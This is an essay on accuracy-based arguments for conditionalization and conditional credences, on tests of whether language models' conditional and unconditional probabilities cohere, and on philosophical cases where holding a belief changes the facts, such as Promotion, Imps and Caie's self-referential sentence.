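Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, consider a person who is about to learn which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, and who decides beforehand what to believe in each case. They prove that, among all such plans, conditionalizing has the highest expected accuracy according to the person's present credences.

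In the example, this can be seen by comparing plans for someone who will learn whether A has occurred and wants to plan their credence in Y. A plan's expected loss is the sum of the called-off losses of the credences planned for A and for not-A. Conditionalizing means planning to move to 0.9 after learning A and to 0.2 after learning not-A, with an expected loss of 0.009 + 0.144 = 0.153. Planning to move to 0.5 instead of 0.9 after learning A raises this to 0.169, and planning to stay at 0.27 in either case raises it to 0.197. Each part of the sum is lowest at the corresponding conditional credence, so no other plan has a lower expected loss. The same argument works for any number of possibilities and any strictly proper scoring rule.

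The theorem assumes that the scoring rule is strictly proper, that the person judges plans by expected accuracy, and that a plan prescribes the same credences whenever the evidence is the same. Without the last assumption, the best plan would be to believe all and only the truths, which nobody could carry out.

The assumption most open to question is that the person is certain they will learn exactly one true proposition from a list of mutually exclusive propositions that cover every possibility. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that a rational person might not know whether they will learn P or the stronger proposition "P and Q", which do not exclude each other. She proves that, in general, the most accurate plan upon learning A is to conditionalize on the fact that one has learned A. This gives the same result as conditionalizing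 on A only when the person is certain that they will learn A exactly when it is true.

Greaves and Wallace assess plans before the evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two later arguments that apply after it has arrived, when a person uses their old credences to choose new ones. Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew calculate expected accuracy over only the possible worlds in which the evidence is true. Dmitri Gallow includes all the worlds but gives every credence the same neutral value wherever the evidence is false. If that value is zero, Gallow's measure is a called-off score. Accuracy-first philosophers therefore have a use for called-off scores, even if they don't score conditional credences.

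### Reasons to score conditional credences directly

The argument that there is nothing left to score works only if the conditional credence is the ratio P(A and Y)/P(A). De Finetti did not assume this. In a 1931 essay translated by Baratgin, he says that one could define conditional probability as the ratio, but the formula for P(A and Y) would then be only a definition in disguise. He preferred to start from what a person would bet on Y given A, and to derive the ratio from the requirement that no combination of the person's bets should lose money for certain.

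Schervish and colleagues prove the equivalent result for scores. Under continuous, strictly proper rules that satisfy some mild conditions, any incoherent set of conditional and unconditional forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total loss whatever happens. Suppose a system reports 0.1 for A, 0.09 for "A and Y", and 0.5 for Y given A, although the first two numbers imply 0.9. Reporting 0.115, 0.06095 and 0.53 instead would give a slightly lower total Brier loss in every case, counting the third report only if A occurs. But 0.53 is still far from the correct 0.9. The theorem is a reason to make one's probabilities agree with each other, but it doesn't determine which of them to change.

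An evaluator can ask a language model for the probability of Y in one prompt and the probability of Y given A in another, and the model need not calculate one answer from the other. The evaluator may therefore learn very little about the conditional answers by scoring the unconditional ones.

Even if a system calculates the ratio, small unconditional errors can become large conditional ones. Suppose the system correctly gives A a probability of 0.1 but gives "A and Y" 0.05 instead of the correct 0.09. This error of 0.04 adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier loss on "A and Y", but it changes the ratio from 0.9 to 0.5 and adds 0.016 to the expected called-off loss. In general, if P(A) is right, an error of size d in P(A and Y) adds d² to the expected Brier loss and d²/P(A) to the expected called-off loss, so a good unconditional score guarantees less when the condition is rarer.

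These errors matter because people plan for unlikely conditions. A bank may need to know what share of its borrowers would default in a severe recession, even if one is improbable. If a system said 50% when the correct figure was 90%, the bank would be badly short of reserves if that recession came. For this purpose, the relevant figure is the average loss over the questions whose conditions came true, and the evaluator has to include enough questions to make it reliable.

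### Supposing A, learning A and judging "if A then Y"

A called-off score is appropriate only if the system was asked for P(Y|A), and with some similar prompts, it is asked for something else. The clearest way to request P(Y|A) is "Suppose A. How likely is Y?" Gilio and Sanfilippo define P(Y|A) as the degree of belief in Y when one assumes A "and nothing more".

When someone tells a system that A has happened, the system also learns that the person chose to mention A. Suppose that 20 out of 100 patients with a fever have a serious infection, so the probability of infection given a fever is 0.2. Patients with the infection mention their fever to a chatbot 90% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time. Then 18 patients with the infection and 24 without it will mention a fever, so the probability of infection given that a patient mentions a fever is 18/42, or about 0.43. A system that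 gives different answers to "suppose this patient has a fever" and "I have a fever" could therefore be right both times. Schoenfield describes this situation, in which one should conditionalize on having learned A. The user could also be mistaken or lying, whereas a supposition doesn't need to be checked.

The two prompts also call for different scores. De Finetti begins his chapter *Conditional Prevision and Probability* by observing that every probability is conditional on a person's state of information, which people normally leave out of the notation. Telling the system "A has happened" adds to its state of information, as news does in a forecasting prompt, so the ordinary Brier score applies to the answer. That score tests how the system responds to evidence, while a called-off score tests its answer about A from before anyone knew whether A would occur.

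The question "How probable is it that if A, then Y?" is harder to interpret. In elementary logic, "if A then Y" is false only when A is true and Y is false. On this reading, its probability in the worked example is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, although P(Y|A) is 0.9. If an evaluator marked the statement as true whenever A did not occur, a strictly proper rule would reward a system for reporting 0.99. Most people don't interpret the question this way. *Probabilistic inferences from conjoined to iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2017) cites a series of psychological studies in which people's answers tended towards P(Y|A).

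People also care whether A has anything to do with Y. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd even if the TV almost certainly works. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) tested whether relevance also affects language models' judgments. It gave two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models 144 conditional statements about everyday situations, taken from an earlier study of people. In some statements A supported Y, in some it counted against Y, and in others it was irrelevant. Each model rated three things from 0 to 100: the probability of Y supposing A, the probability of "if A then Y", and the acceptability of "if A then Y".

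Orth and colleagues analyzed the models' probability and acceptability ratings of "if A then Y" statements together, and found that the ratings rose by less than the models' own P(Y|A). They should have risen point for point if the models had treated the probability of "if A then Y" as P(Y|A). With a plain prompt, ratings rose by 6.5 points for every 10-point increase in P(Y|A) for the larger Llama model, and by only 2.1 points for the larger Qwen model. The Qwen model also rated statements about 30 points higher when A supported Y than when A was irrelevant, after adjusting for the difference in P(Y|A). This effect was only about 1 point for the Llama model, but grew to 19 points when the prompt included three worked examples.

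Asking for a probability instead of acceptability changed the average rating little, by at most 6 points with a plain prompt. This suggests that the word "probable" did not make the models ignore relevance. Random variation is probably not the main explanation, because the two larger models gave very similar ratings when Orth and colleagues repeated each question five times.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also had no real outcomes, so it can't show which kind of answer would have been more accurate. But it gives evaluators a good reason to write "suppose A" when they plan to use a called-off score. Otherwise, a system could lose points for treating an irrelevant condition as a reason to doubt the whole statement, even if it can accurately estimate the probability of Y.

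## Whether a model's conditional and unconditional probabilities agree

Evaluators would need fewer tests if a model's conditional and unconditional probabilities agreed. The probabilities of the four combinations of A and Y determine P(Y|A), and P(A), P(Y|A) and P(Y|not A) together determine the probabilities of the four combinations. Evaluators who had scored either full set would then know how good the other was. They can check whether a model's probabilities agree without waiting for outcomes, by comparing its answers with each other.

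### The law of total probability as a test

Let X be the event of interest and z a condition that may or may not hold. The law of total probability is

P(X) = P(z) × P(X|z) + P(not z) × P(X|not z).

The unconditional probability is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each condition is. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that interest rates rise, an 80% chance that a company defaults if they do, and a 20% chance that it defaults if they don't. These answers imply a probability of default of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the model gives 60% when someone asks for that probability directly, its answers are incoherent.

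Researchers often measure the gap in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The log-odds are 0 for p = 0.5 and about 0.41 for p = 0.6, so this model's gap is about 0.41. Log-odds give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Going from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds by about 0.7, the same as going from 33% to 50%.

The gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. The direct answer of 60% would fit the other answers if the chance of a rate rise were two thirds, or if default were certain after a rise.

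### Why incoherence costs accuracy

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.6 in X and also 0.6 in not-X. Exactly one of the two is true, so the total Brier loss is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. A credence of 0.5 in each would also lose the same amount either way, but only 0.50, so the forecaster is certain to do worse than someone who knows only that X either happens or doesn't.

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent set of forecasts about finitely many events, some coherent set scores better however the events turn out. Joyce's argument for coherence uses this result for the Brier score, and the paper proves it for every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, with scores added across events. If a set is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every case.

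For the Brier score, the proof is mostly geometry. Each forecast is a point whose coordinates are the credence in X and the credence in not-X. The two possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to either outcome is 0.50, and the squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.02, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either outcome is 0.52. With more events, the line becomes a solid with the possible outcomes at its corners, and moving an outside point to the nearest point of the solid brings it closer to every corner. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence.

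Later work weakened the conditions. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) recounts that Richard Pettigrew announced a version that does not require adding up scores, but his proof was flawed, and Nielsen and Pruss found correct proofs. Pruss also identifies the weakest condition that can replace continuity. Some condition is necessary, because Schervish and colleagues give an example with a discontinuous, strictly proper rule in which no coherent set of probabilities does at least as well as a certain incoherent set in every case.

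The theorem also applies to the default example, because Schervish and colleagues extended it to called-off scores. But the gains it guarantees can be small compared with what better information could achieve. If X has a probability of 0.9, a model that reports 0.6 for both X and not-X has an expected loss of 0.52. Changing both reports to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.50, whereas reporting 0.9 for X and 0.1 for not-X would reduce it to 0.18.

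### Early checks on forecasters

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing models for logical consistency on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Paleka and other colleagues later developed such checks for forecasters, measuring violations by arbitrage, the profit someone could guarantee by betting at the model's stated probabilities. If a model gives 60% to one team winning a final and 50% to the other, a bookmaker can sell it both bets for a total of 1.10 and pay out exactly 1, whichever team wins. Feng (2026) notes in *JevBench* that forecasters with more consistent answers in that later work tended to get better Brier scores later.

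Three papers from 2025 show signs of progress. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites both lines of work as evidence that larger models violate the axioms less often. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested handled mutually exclusive and nested prediction markets correctly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the checks of Paleka and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% in one check on "A and B", but rose by 46% in the check on an event and its negation.

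Most of these checks concern events that the questions state outright. A model could learn to make P(X) and P(not X) add up to 1 and still give conditional answers that are inconsistent with its unconditional ones.

### Seven models and a hidden variable

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities obey the law of total probability, using a condition z that the model had to infer from records in the prompt. The work grew out of Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations of the data. Developers would train that system to make the two answers agree. Potash asked whether current models' two answers already agree without such training.

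The test has four families of items:

- In the source items, one to three news sources with known track records report on a claim, and z is whether a particular source is careful or careless.
- The diagnostic items contain an inspection log for a machine, and z is which of three faults it has.
- The causal items contain a table of counts, such as how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. Here z is a factor that affected both the charging method and the result, such as the production line.
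- The HoVer items use factual claims from an existing dataset of that name, split into parts and with invented names so that models can't answer from memory. Here z is whether a linking part is true, or what kind of source reported it.

All but the causal items come in two versions, one that gives every probability as a number and one that uses words such as "usually".

In one source item, three outlets report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that one of them, a gazette, is careful is 0.258. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash put each question to the model in a separate single-turn call, so the model never saw its other answers. It then compared the direct answer for P(X) with the decomposed answer,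 the average calculated from the other four. For the conditional questions, the prompt told the model to suppose it had learned from "a completely reliable check" that z was true. This wording makes it unlikely that the model treated z as a report that might be mistaken.

Each of the seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The average gap between direct and decomposed answers ranged from 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or from 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

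| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Gaps above 0.5 (of 130) | Decomposed answer nearer the truth in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 2 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 4 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 20 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 25 | 64% |
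| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 26 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 32 | 28% |

A gap can arise simply because a model's answers change with the wording. To separate this noise from persistent incoherence, Potash asked some of the items in three wordings. If a model's gap is +0.3 in one wording, −0.3 in another and zero in the third, it averages out, but a gap of +0.3 in all three remains. The persistent gap is the typical size of what remains, after subtracting the noise that three wordings are too few to remove:

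(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap over the three wordings)² − (rewording noise)²/3.

Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap. Most of GLM's is noise, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, but most of Gemini's would remain. DeepSeek's direct and decomposed answers match almost exactly on most items and disagree persistently on a few, so its persistent gap, which gives extra weight to large values, can exceed its mean gap. The 95% interval for the persistent gap excludes zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT. The estimate for Opus is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14, so Opus may be no more coherent than GPT.

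The gaps nearly vanished when the source and diagnostic items gave every number, so the models can do the arithmetic. The gaps were largest on the HoVer items described in words, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. On diagnostic items described in words, they averaged 0.08 and 0.11 for the same two models. This suggests that the models have more trouble reasoning through several linked claims than turning words into numbers. Reasoning for longer did not seem to help. GPT and Opus used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, and DeepSeek used about 16,900. When Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wordings that led a model to reason for longer did not produce more coherent answers.

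On the causal items, nearly every answer about the effect of imposing a treatment matched the figure calculated from the model's other answers. The two exceptions, one from DeepSeek and one from GLM, concerned the same table. DeepSeek gave 0.6735 as the probability that a battery would keep its capacity if someone imposed slow charging, but the correct answer was 0.605. DeepSeek's figure is the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity, 132 out of 196, which is P(Y|A) rather than P(Y|do(A)). GLM made the same mistake about fast charging.

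### Which answer was nearer the truth

Because every item had a known correct probability, Potash could also check whether incoherent answers were less accurate. Within each model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error of direct answers with a gap above 0.5 was two to five times that of direct answers with a gap of at most 0.1.

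Part of this correlation is mechanical. Two answers that are both close to the truth must be close to each other:

|direct − decomposed| ≤ |direct − truth| + |decomposed − truth|.

A gap of 0.5 therefore guarantees that at least one of the two answers is off by 0.25 or more. Even if the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37. Haiku's correlation of 0.40 is hardly higher, while GPT's of 0.62 is well above that. The gap is still a useful warning because we can calculate it without knowing the truth, but its correlation with error is weaker evidence than it looks for a common cause of incoherence and inaccuracy.

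When the gap between a model's direct and decomposed answers exceeded 0.5, which answer was more accurate depended on the model. Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 1.68 in log-odds, compared with 1.25 for its decomposed answers. Direct answers were more accurate for Haiku (0.89 against 1.41) and DeepSeek (0.75 against 1.09). Grok and GLM showed little difference, and GPT and Opus had too few gaps that large to tell. Over all items, including the coherent ones, every model's decomposed answer was closer to the truth less than half the time.

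Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a similar split between two models that return probabilities over a fixed list of options instead of text. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Laya, an open model, classified short texts. Joy compared the probability each model gave a label directly with the probability of the label's broad category times the probability of the label given that category. On a dataset of user requests with 150 labels in ten categories, choosing the label with the highest product instead of the highest direct probability lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

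### Separate conversations and shared ones

Much of the incoherence disappears when models can see their earlier answers, which Potash's models could not. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used forecasting questions to test whether three models follow three rules. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility must add up to 1, an event can't be more probable than one it implies, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. With each question in a separate chat, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in one.

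Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same effect with forecasts of daily stock returns. They gave each of 15 models the past 60 days of returns and asked for the probabilities that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. Buying the first two bets and selling the third, with a third of a unit on each, earns about 0.011 whatever the market does.

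With a separate prompt for each range, the average profit went from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that models know the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to another. If so, coherence within a shared conversation is weak evidence about the answers a model would give in separate ones. A model that has just written 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 can use them to calculate 0.5 for the direct question, and an error in one of those numbers will make the new answer wrong too. Different users ask their questions in separate conversations, so an evaluator who wants to know what answers users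 will get should also ask each question separately.

### Coherent and wrong

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. The 15 models ranked similarly by arbitrage profit and by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy, since the profits differed by a factor of about 100 while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training, which would make their Brier scores better than they should be.

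Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that common methods of reducing calibration error left violations of coherence unchanged. Li and colleagues, whose Qwen3.8-27B results appear above, also tested Jev, which its developer trained for calibrated decisions. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would explain.

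A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent and know nothing about what it is forecasting. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Feng tested 21 models on 50 laws of probability and choice, and their scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100. For comparison, Feng included a procedure that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. It scored 89.4, higher than any model, although its accuracy of 39.8% was no better than chance.

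A model can pass the test of total probability even when its conditional answers are wrong. In the default example, suppose the correct probabilities of default are 0.8 if rates rise and 0.2 if they don't. A model that swaps them still gets 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 for default overall. Its answers are coherent and its direct answer is correct, so an evaluator can find the mistake only by scoring the conditional answers.

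## Two ways to compute expected accuracy when a belief changes the facts

Even if we score the conditional answers, we still have to choose which probabilities to use as weights when calculating a credence's expected accuracy. The choice matters when holding a belief changes the chance that it is true, as with the basketball player's free throw.

### The formulas

Let P be the agent's present credences and b the set of credences under assessment. Let w be one way for the relevant propositions to turn out true or false, and L(b, w) the total Brier loss of b in that case. Maximizing expected accuracy means minimizing the expected loss, and there are three ways to calculate it:

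Unconditional: sum of P(w) × L(b, w)

Given adoption, evidential version: sum of P(w | the agent adopts b) × L(b, w)

Given adoption, causal version: sum of P(w | do(the agent adopts b)) × L(b, w)

Each sum runs over every possible w, and the three formulas differ only in how they weight the losses. The philosopher Jennifer Carr compares the three in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* and calls the unconditional version "nonconsequentialist", because it leaves out what would happen if the agent adopted b.

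The three formulas agree when adopting the belief neither affects the facts nor provides evidence about them. If learning that the agent had adopted b would not change the probability of any w, then P(w | the agent adopts b) equals P(w), and the evidential sum equals the unconditional one. If causing the agent to adopt b would not change those probabilities either, the causal sum is also the same. All three then give the best score to the agent's present credences, because the Brier score is strictly proper.

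Konek and Levinstein point out that decision theorists met the same problem with ordinary actions. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice weights outcomes by unconditional probabilities, and he meant it only for cases where the act does not affect those probabilities. Without that restriction, it would imply that people should never turn on the oven, because whether they eat well or go hungry, they are better off if they haven't paid for gas.

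The two versions of assessment given adoption can disagree when a belief is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose half the patients with an illness have an inherited trait that makes them both confident and resilient. Patients with the trait develop a credence of 0.9 that they will recover, and 90% of them do. The others develop a credence of 0.1, and 10% of them recover. A patient who doesn't know whether she has the trait starts with a credence of 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25 on any of the formulas.

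On the evidential version, a credence of 0.9 is better. Adopting it would be a sign of the trait, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. On the causal version, talking herself into a credence of 0.9 leaves her chance of recovery at 50%, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.41. In this example, the unconditional formula agrees with the causal one, also giving 0.41.

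In the examples below, the belief itself changes the facts and the agent knows exactly how, so the evidential and causal versions agree, and "given adoption" refers to both.

### Promotion and Leap

Hilary Greaves, one of the two philosophers who proved the theorem about conditionalizing, published several such cases in 2013. In Promotion, Alice's boss is insecure and prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice can't act, so what counts is her real credence that she will get the promotion. If that credence is x, her chance is 1 − x. (A rule of this kind is a reaction function, with a credence in place of a report.)

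If Alice adopts a credence of y, she gets the promotion with probability 1 − y and has a loss of (1 − y)², and otherwise she has a loss of y². Her expected loss given adoption is

(1 − y)³ + y³ = 0.25 + 3(y − 0.5)²,

which is lowest at y = 0.5.

The unconditional calculation is more complicated. Suppose Alice's credence is now 0.2. If she uses 0.2 as the weight, 0.2 will have the lowest expected loss, because the Brier score is strictly proper. But Alice knows that her chance is 0.8. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a rule that people who are certain of the chances should use them as weights, even where their own credences differ. Under this rule, Alice's credence of 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.52, while a credence of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16.

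But she can't settle there, because if she moved to 0.8, her chance would fall to 0.2, and she would then prefer a credence of 0.2. Her credence matches the chance it produces only at 0.5. Such a credence is self-supporting, meaning that a person who holds it and knows the resulting chances does not expect any other credence to be more accurate.

So Promotion has exactly one self-supporting credence, and assessment given adoption also yields it. The match depends on the symmetry of the example. If Alice's chance were 1 − 0.5x instead, the self-supporting credence would be 2/3. But the expected loss given adoption would be 1 − 2.5y + 2y², which is lowest at y = 0.625. Her chance would then be about 0.69, so she would know that her credence was too low.

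In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will make it is x, his chance is also x. This extends the free-throw example to every possible credence. Given adoption, the expected loss of a credence y is

y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y).

This is zero at y = 0 and y = 1 and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at y = 0.5. So Bob would do best to be certain of either success or failure. The two score equally because only accuracy counts.

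On the unconditional calculation, Bob should keep his current credence, whatever it is, because every credence matches the chance it produces. The basketball player should stay at 0.5 for the same reason. Leap therefore tests how a method handles many self-supporting credences. Unconditional assessment gives Bob no basis for choosing among them, whereas assessment given adoption favors those that make the outcome more predictable.

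Carr uses a case with the same structure to show that assessment given adoption can conflict with conditionalizing. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Before hearing this, your conditional credence in success given the teacher's claim was 0.5. Conditionalizing on the claim therefore means adopting 0.5, but assessment given adoption recommends 0 or 1. The case shows that Greaves and Wallace's theorem fails if one replaces their unconditional weights with probabilities given adoption. It doesn't refute the theorem as they state it.

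### Imps: giving up one truth for ten others

Promotion and Leap each involve a single proposition, but in Imps, a belief about one proposition affects the truth of others. Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and may come out to play in a minute. The ten can read Emily's mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x. That probability is 1/2 if she is certain that the child is there, and 1 if she is certain that no child is there.

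Suppose Emily's credences about the ten always match their chances. Her loss on the child in plain view is (1 − x)². For each of the others, her credence and the chance are both 1 − 0.5x, so the expected loss is the unpredictability term p(1 − p), with p = 1 − 0.5x:

(1 − 0.5x) × 0.5x = 0.5x − 0.25x².

Adding the loss on the visible child to ten of these gives

(1 − x)² + 10(0.5x − 0.25x²) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

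This rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1.

| Credence in the visible child | Loss on that child | Expected loss on the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Expected accuracy given adoption is therefore highest if Emily denies that there is a child in front of her. She accepts the largest possible error about one proposition in return for perfect accuracy about ten others. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe.

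Emily's best credence depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With n children, her total expected loss is 1 + (n/4 − 1)(2x − x²). If n is three or less, she does best to believe what she sees (x = 1). If n is four, every credence has an expected loss of 1, and if n is five or more, she does best to deny what she sees (x = 0).

The scoring rule matters too. Under the logarithmic score, a credence of 0 in the visible child gives an infinite loss, so Emily should not go that far. But with ten children, her expected loss is about 6.9 at a credence of 1 and about 4.2 at a credence of 0.06, so she should still be nearly certain that the child she sees is not there. Konek and Levinstein note that for any measure of accuracy, someone could design a version of the case in which taking the bribe gives the best score.

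The unconditional calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose Emily is certain of the visible child and has a credence of 1/2 in each of the others. By her present credences, her expected loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. She uses the same weights to assess the bribe. Credence 0 in the visible child has a loss of 1, and credence 1 in each of the others has an expected loss of 0.5, for a total of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. By this calculation, she should keep her credences. But it leaves out the only reason to take the bribe, which is that all ten children would come out if she did.

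Suppose Emily has already taken the bribe. She has credence 0 in the visible child and credence 1 in each of the other ten, for a total loss of 1. She can still see the child, and she knows the other ten are certain to come out. If she weights outcomes by these known chances, being certain of all eleven children has an expected loss of 0, so she should prefer that to her own credences. But if she became certain of all eleven, each of the ten would have only a 1/2 chance of coming out, and her expected loss would rise to 5.

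The answer here depends on Konek and Levinstein's rule about known chances. If Emily used her own credences as weights after taking the bribe, she would calculate an expected loss of zero for them and see nothing wrong with them. Konek and Levinstein admit that the rule is not fully general, because it would give the wrong result if someone could gain accuracy by deliberately misjudging the chances.

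The expected accuracy of a set of credences given adoption may have no definite value until someone specifies how they are adopted. In another version of Imps from the same paper, Emily can reach any set of credences by two mental processes. The first affects the children as before, and the second leaves each of them with a chance of 1/2. When Emily denies that the visible child is there and is certain of the other ten, her expected loss is 1 if she used the first process and 6 if she used the second.

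Imps tests whether a method allows trade-offs between propositions. It has only one set of self-supporting credences, certainty about the visible child and 1/2 for each of the others, so it doesn't require a choice among several as Leap does. A method that recommends taking the bribe does so because it adds up accuracy across all eleven propositions and includes the effect of one belief on the rest.

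### A proposition that is true only if one doubts it

In another 2013 paper, the philosopher Michael Caie argued that accuracy considerations can even favor incoherent credences. His example, which *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) discusses at length, is a sentence about itself. A simplified version reads, "My credence in this sentence is below one half." The sentence is true if the person's credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise.

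No coherent credence in the sentence is self-supporting for someone who knows their own credences. A person with a credence of 0.7 knows the sentence is false, so their credence should be 0. But a person with a credence of 0 knows it is true, so their credence should be 1.

One pair of credences still scores best under assessment given adoption. The table shows the total Brier loss on the sentence and its negation for several pairs, using the truth value the sentence would have if the person adopted that pair.

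| Credence in the sentence | Credence in its negation | The sentence is then | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | true | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0 | true | 0.260 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 |

The best pair of credences is 0.5 in the sentence and 1 in its negation, which add up to 1.5. The sentence is false if the person's credence in it is at least 0.5 and true otherwise, so 0.5 is the closest that credence can get to the sentence's truth value. At 0.5 the sentence is false, so certainty in its negation is exactly right. The best coherent pair, 0.5 in each, has twice the loss.

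This is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower loss however things turn out, because the theorem compares the two sets while holding the truth of the sentence fixed. The coherent pair 0.25 and 0.75 has a loss of 0.125 if the sentence is false and 1.125 if it is true, lower than the losses of 0.25 and 1.25 for the incoherent pair 0.5 and 1. But moving from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75 would make the sentence true, and the person's loss would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

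*How to express self-referential probability* focuses on the principle of introspection rather than blaming the self-reference. The principle says that a person with a given credence is certain of having it. Together with coherence, a naive statement of the principle leads to a contradiction for sentences like Caie's. The paper restates the principle with a truth predicate, so that it concerns what it is true to say about one's credences, and shows that this version is consistent. The drawback is a less familiar theory of probability. Campbell-Moore, who develops the same approach, explains that it can give sentences ranges of probability instead of single numbers, and that it drops some of the usual axioms.

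This addresses the logical contradiction, but Caie's problem about accuracy doesn't need a self-referential sentence. Carr describes a handstand that you will manage if and only if your credence in managing it is at most 0.5. The proposition that you will do a handstand isn't paradoxical, yet the best pair of credences, given that you adopt them, is 0.5 for success and 0 for failure, again with a loss of 0.25.

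Campbell-Moore argues more directly that we should reject assessing credences only by how accurate they would be if adopted, because doing so has consequences far stranger than incoherence. For some sentences, this method would require a person to be wrong about their own credences, to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, or to have credences below zero.

She constructs such sentences so that one chosen pair of credences has a lower loss than every pair near it. For example, a sentence could be true if one's credences in it and its negation are exactly 1 and −0.1. It would be false for every other pair at least as close to 1 and 0 as that one, and true for all pairs further away. Credences of 1 and 0 then make the sentence false and have a loss of 2. Credences of 1 and −0.1 make it true and have a loss of 0.01, the lowest available. Someone who already accepts incoherent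 credences could accept a negative credence as well, but the results then become harder to see as discoveries about rational belief. Campbell-Moore instead recommends using one's current credences to judge possible ones, which is the unconditional method.

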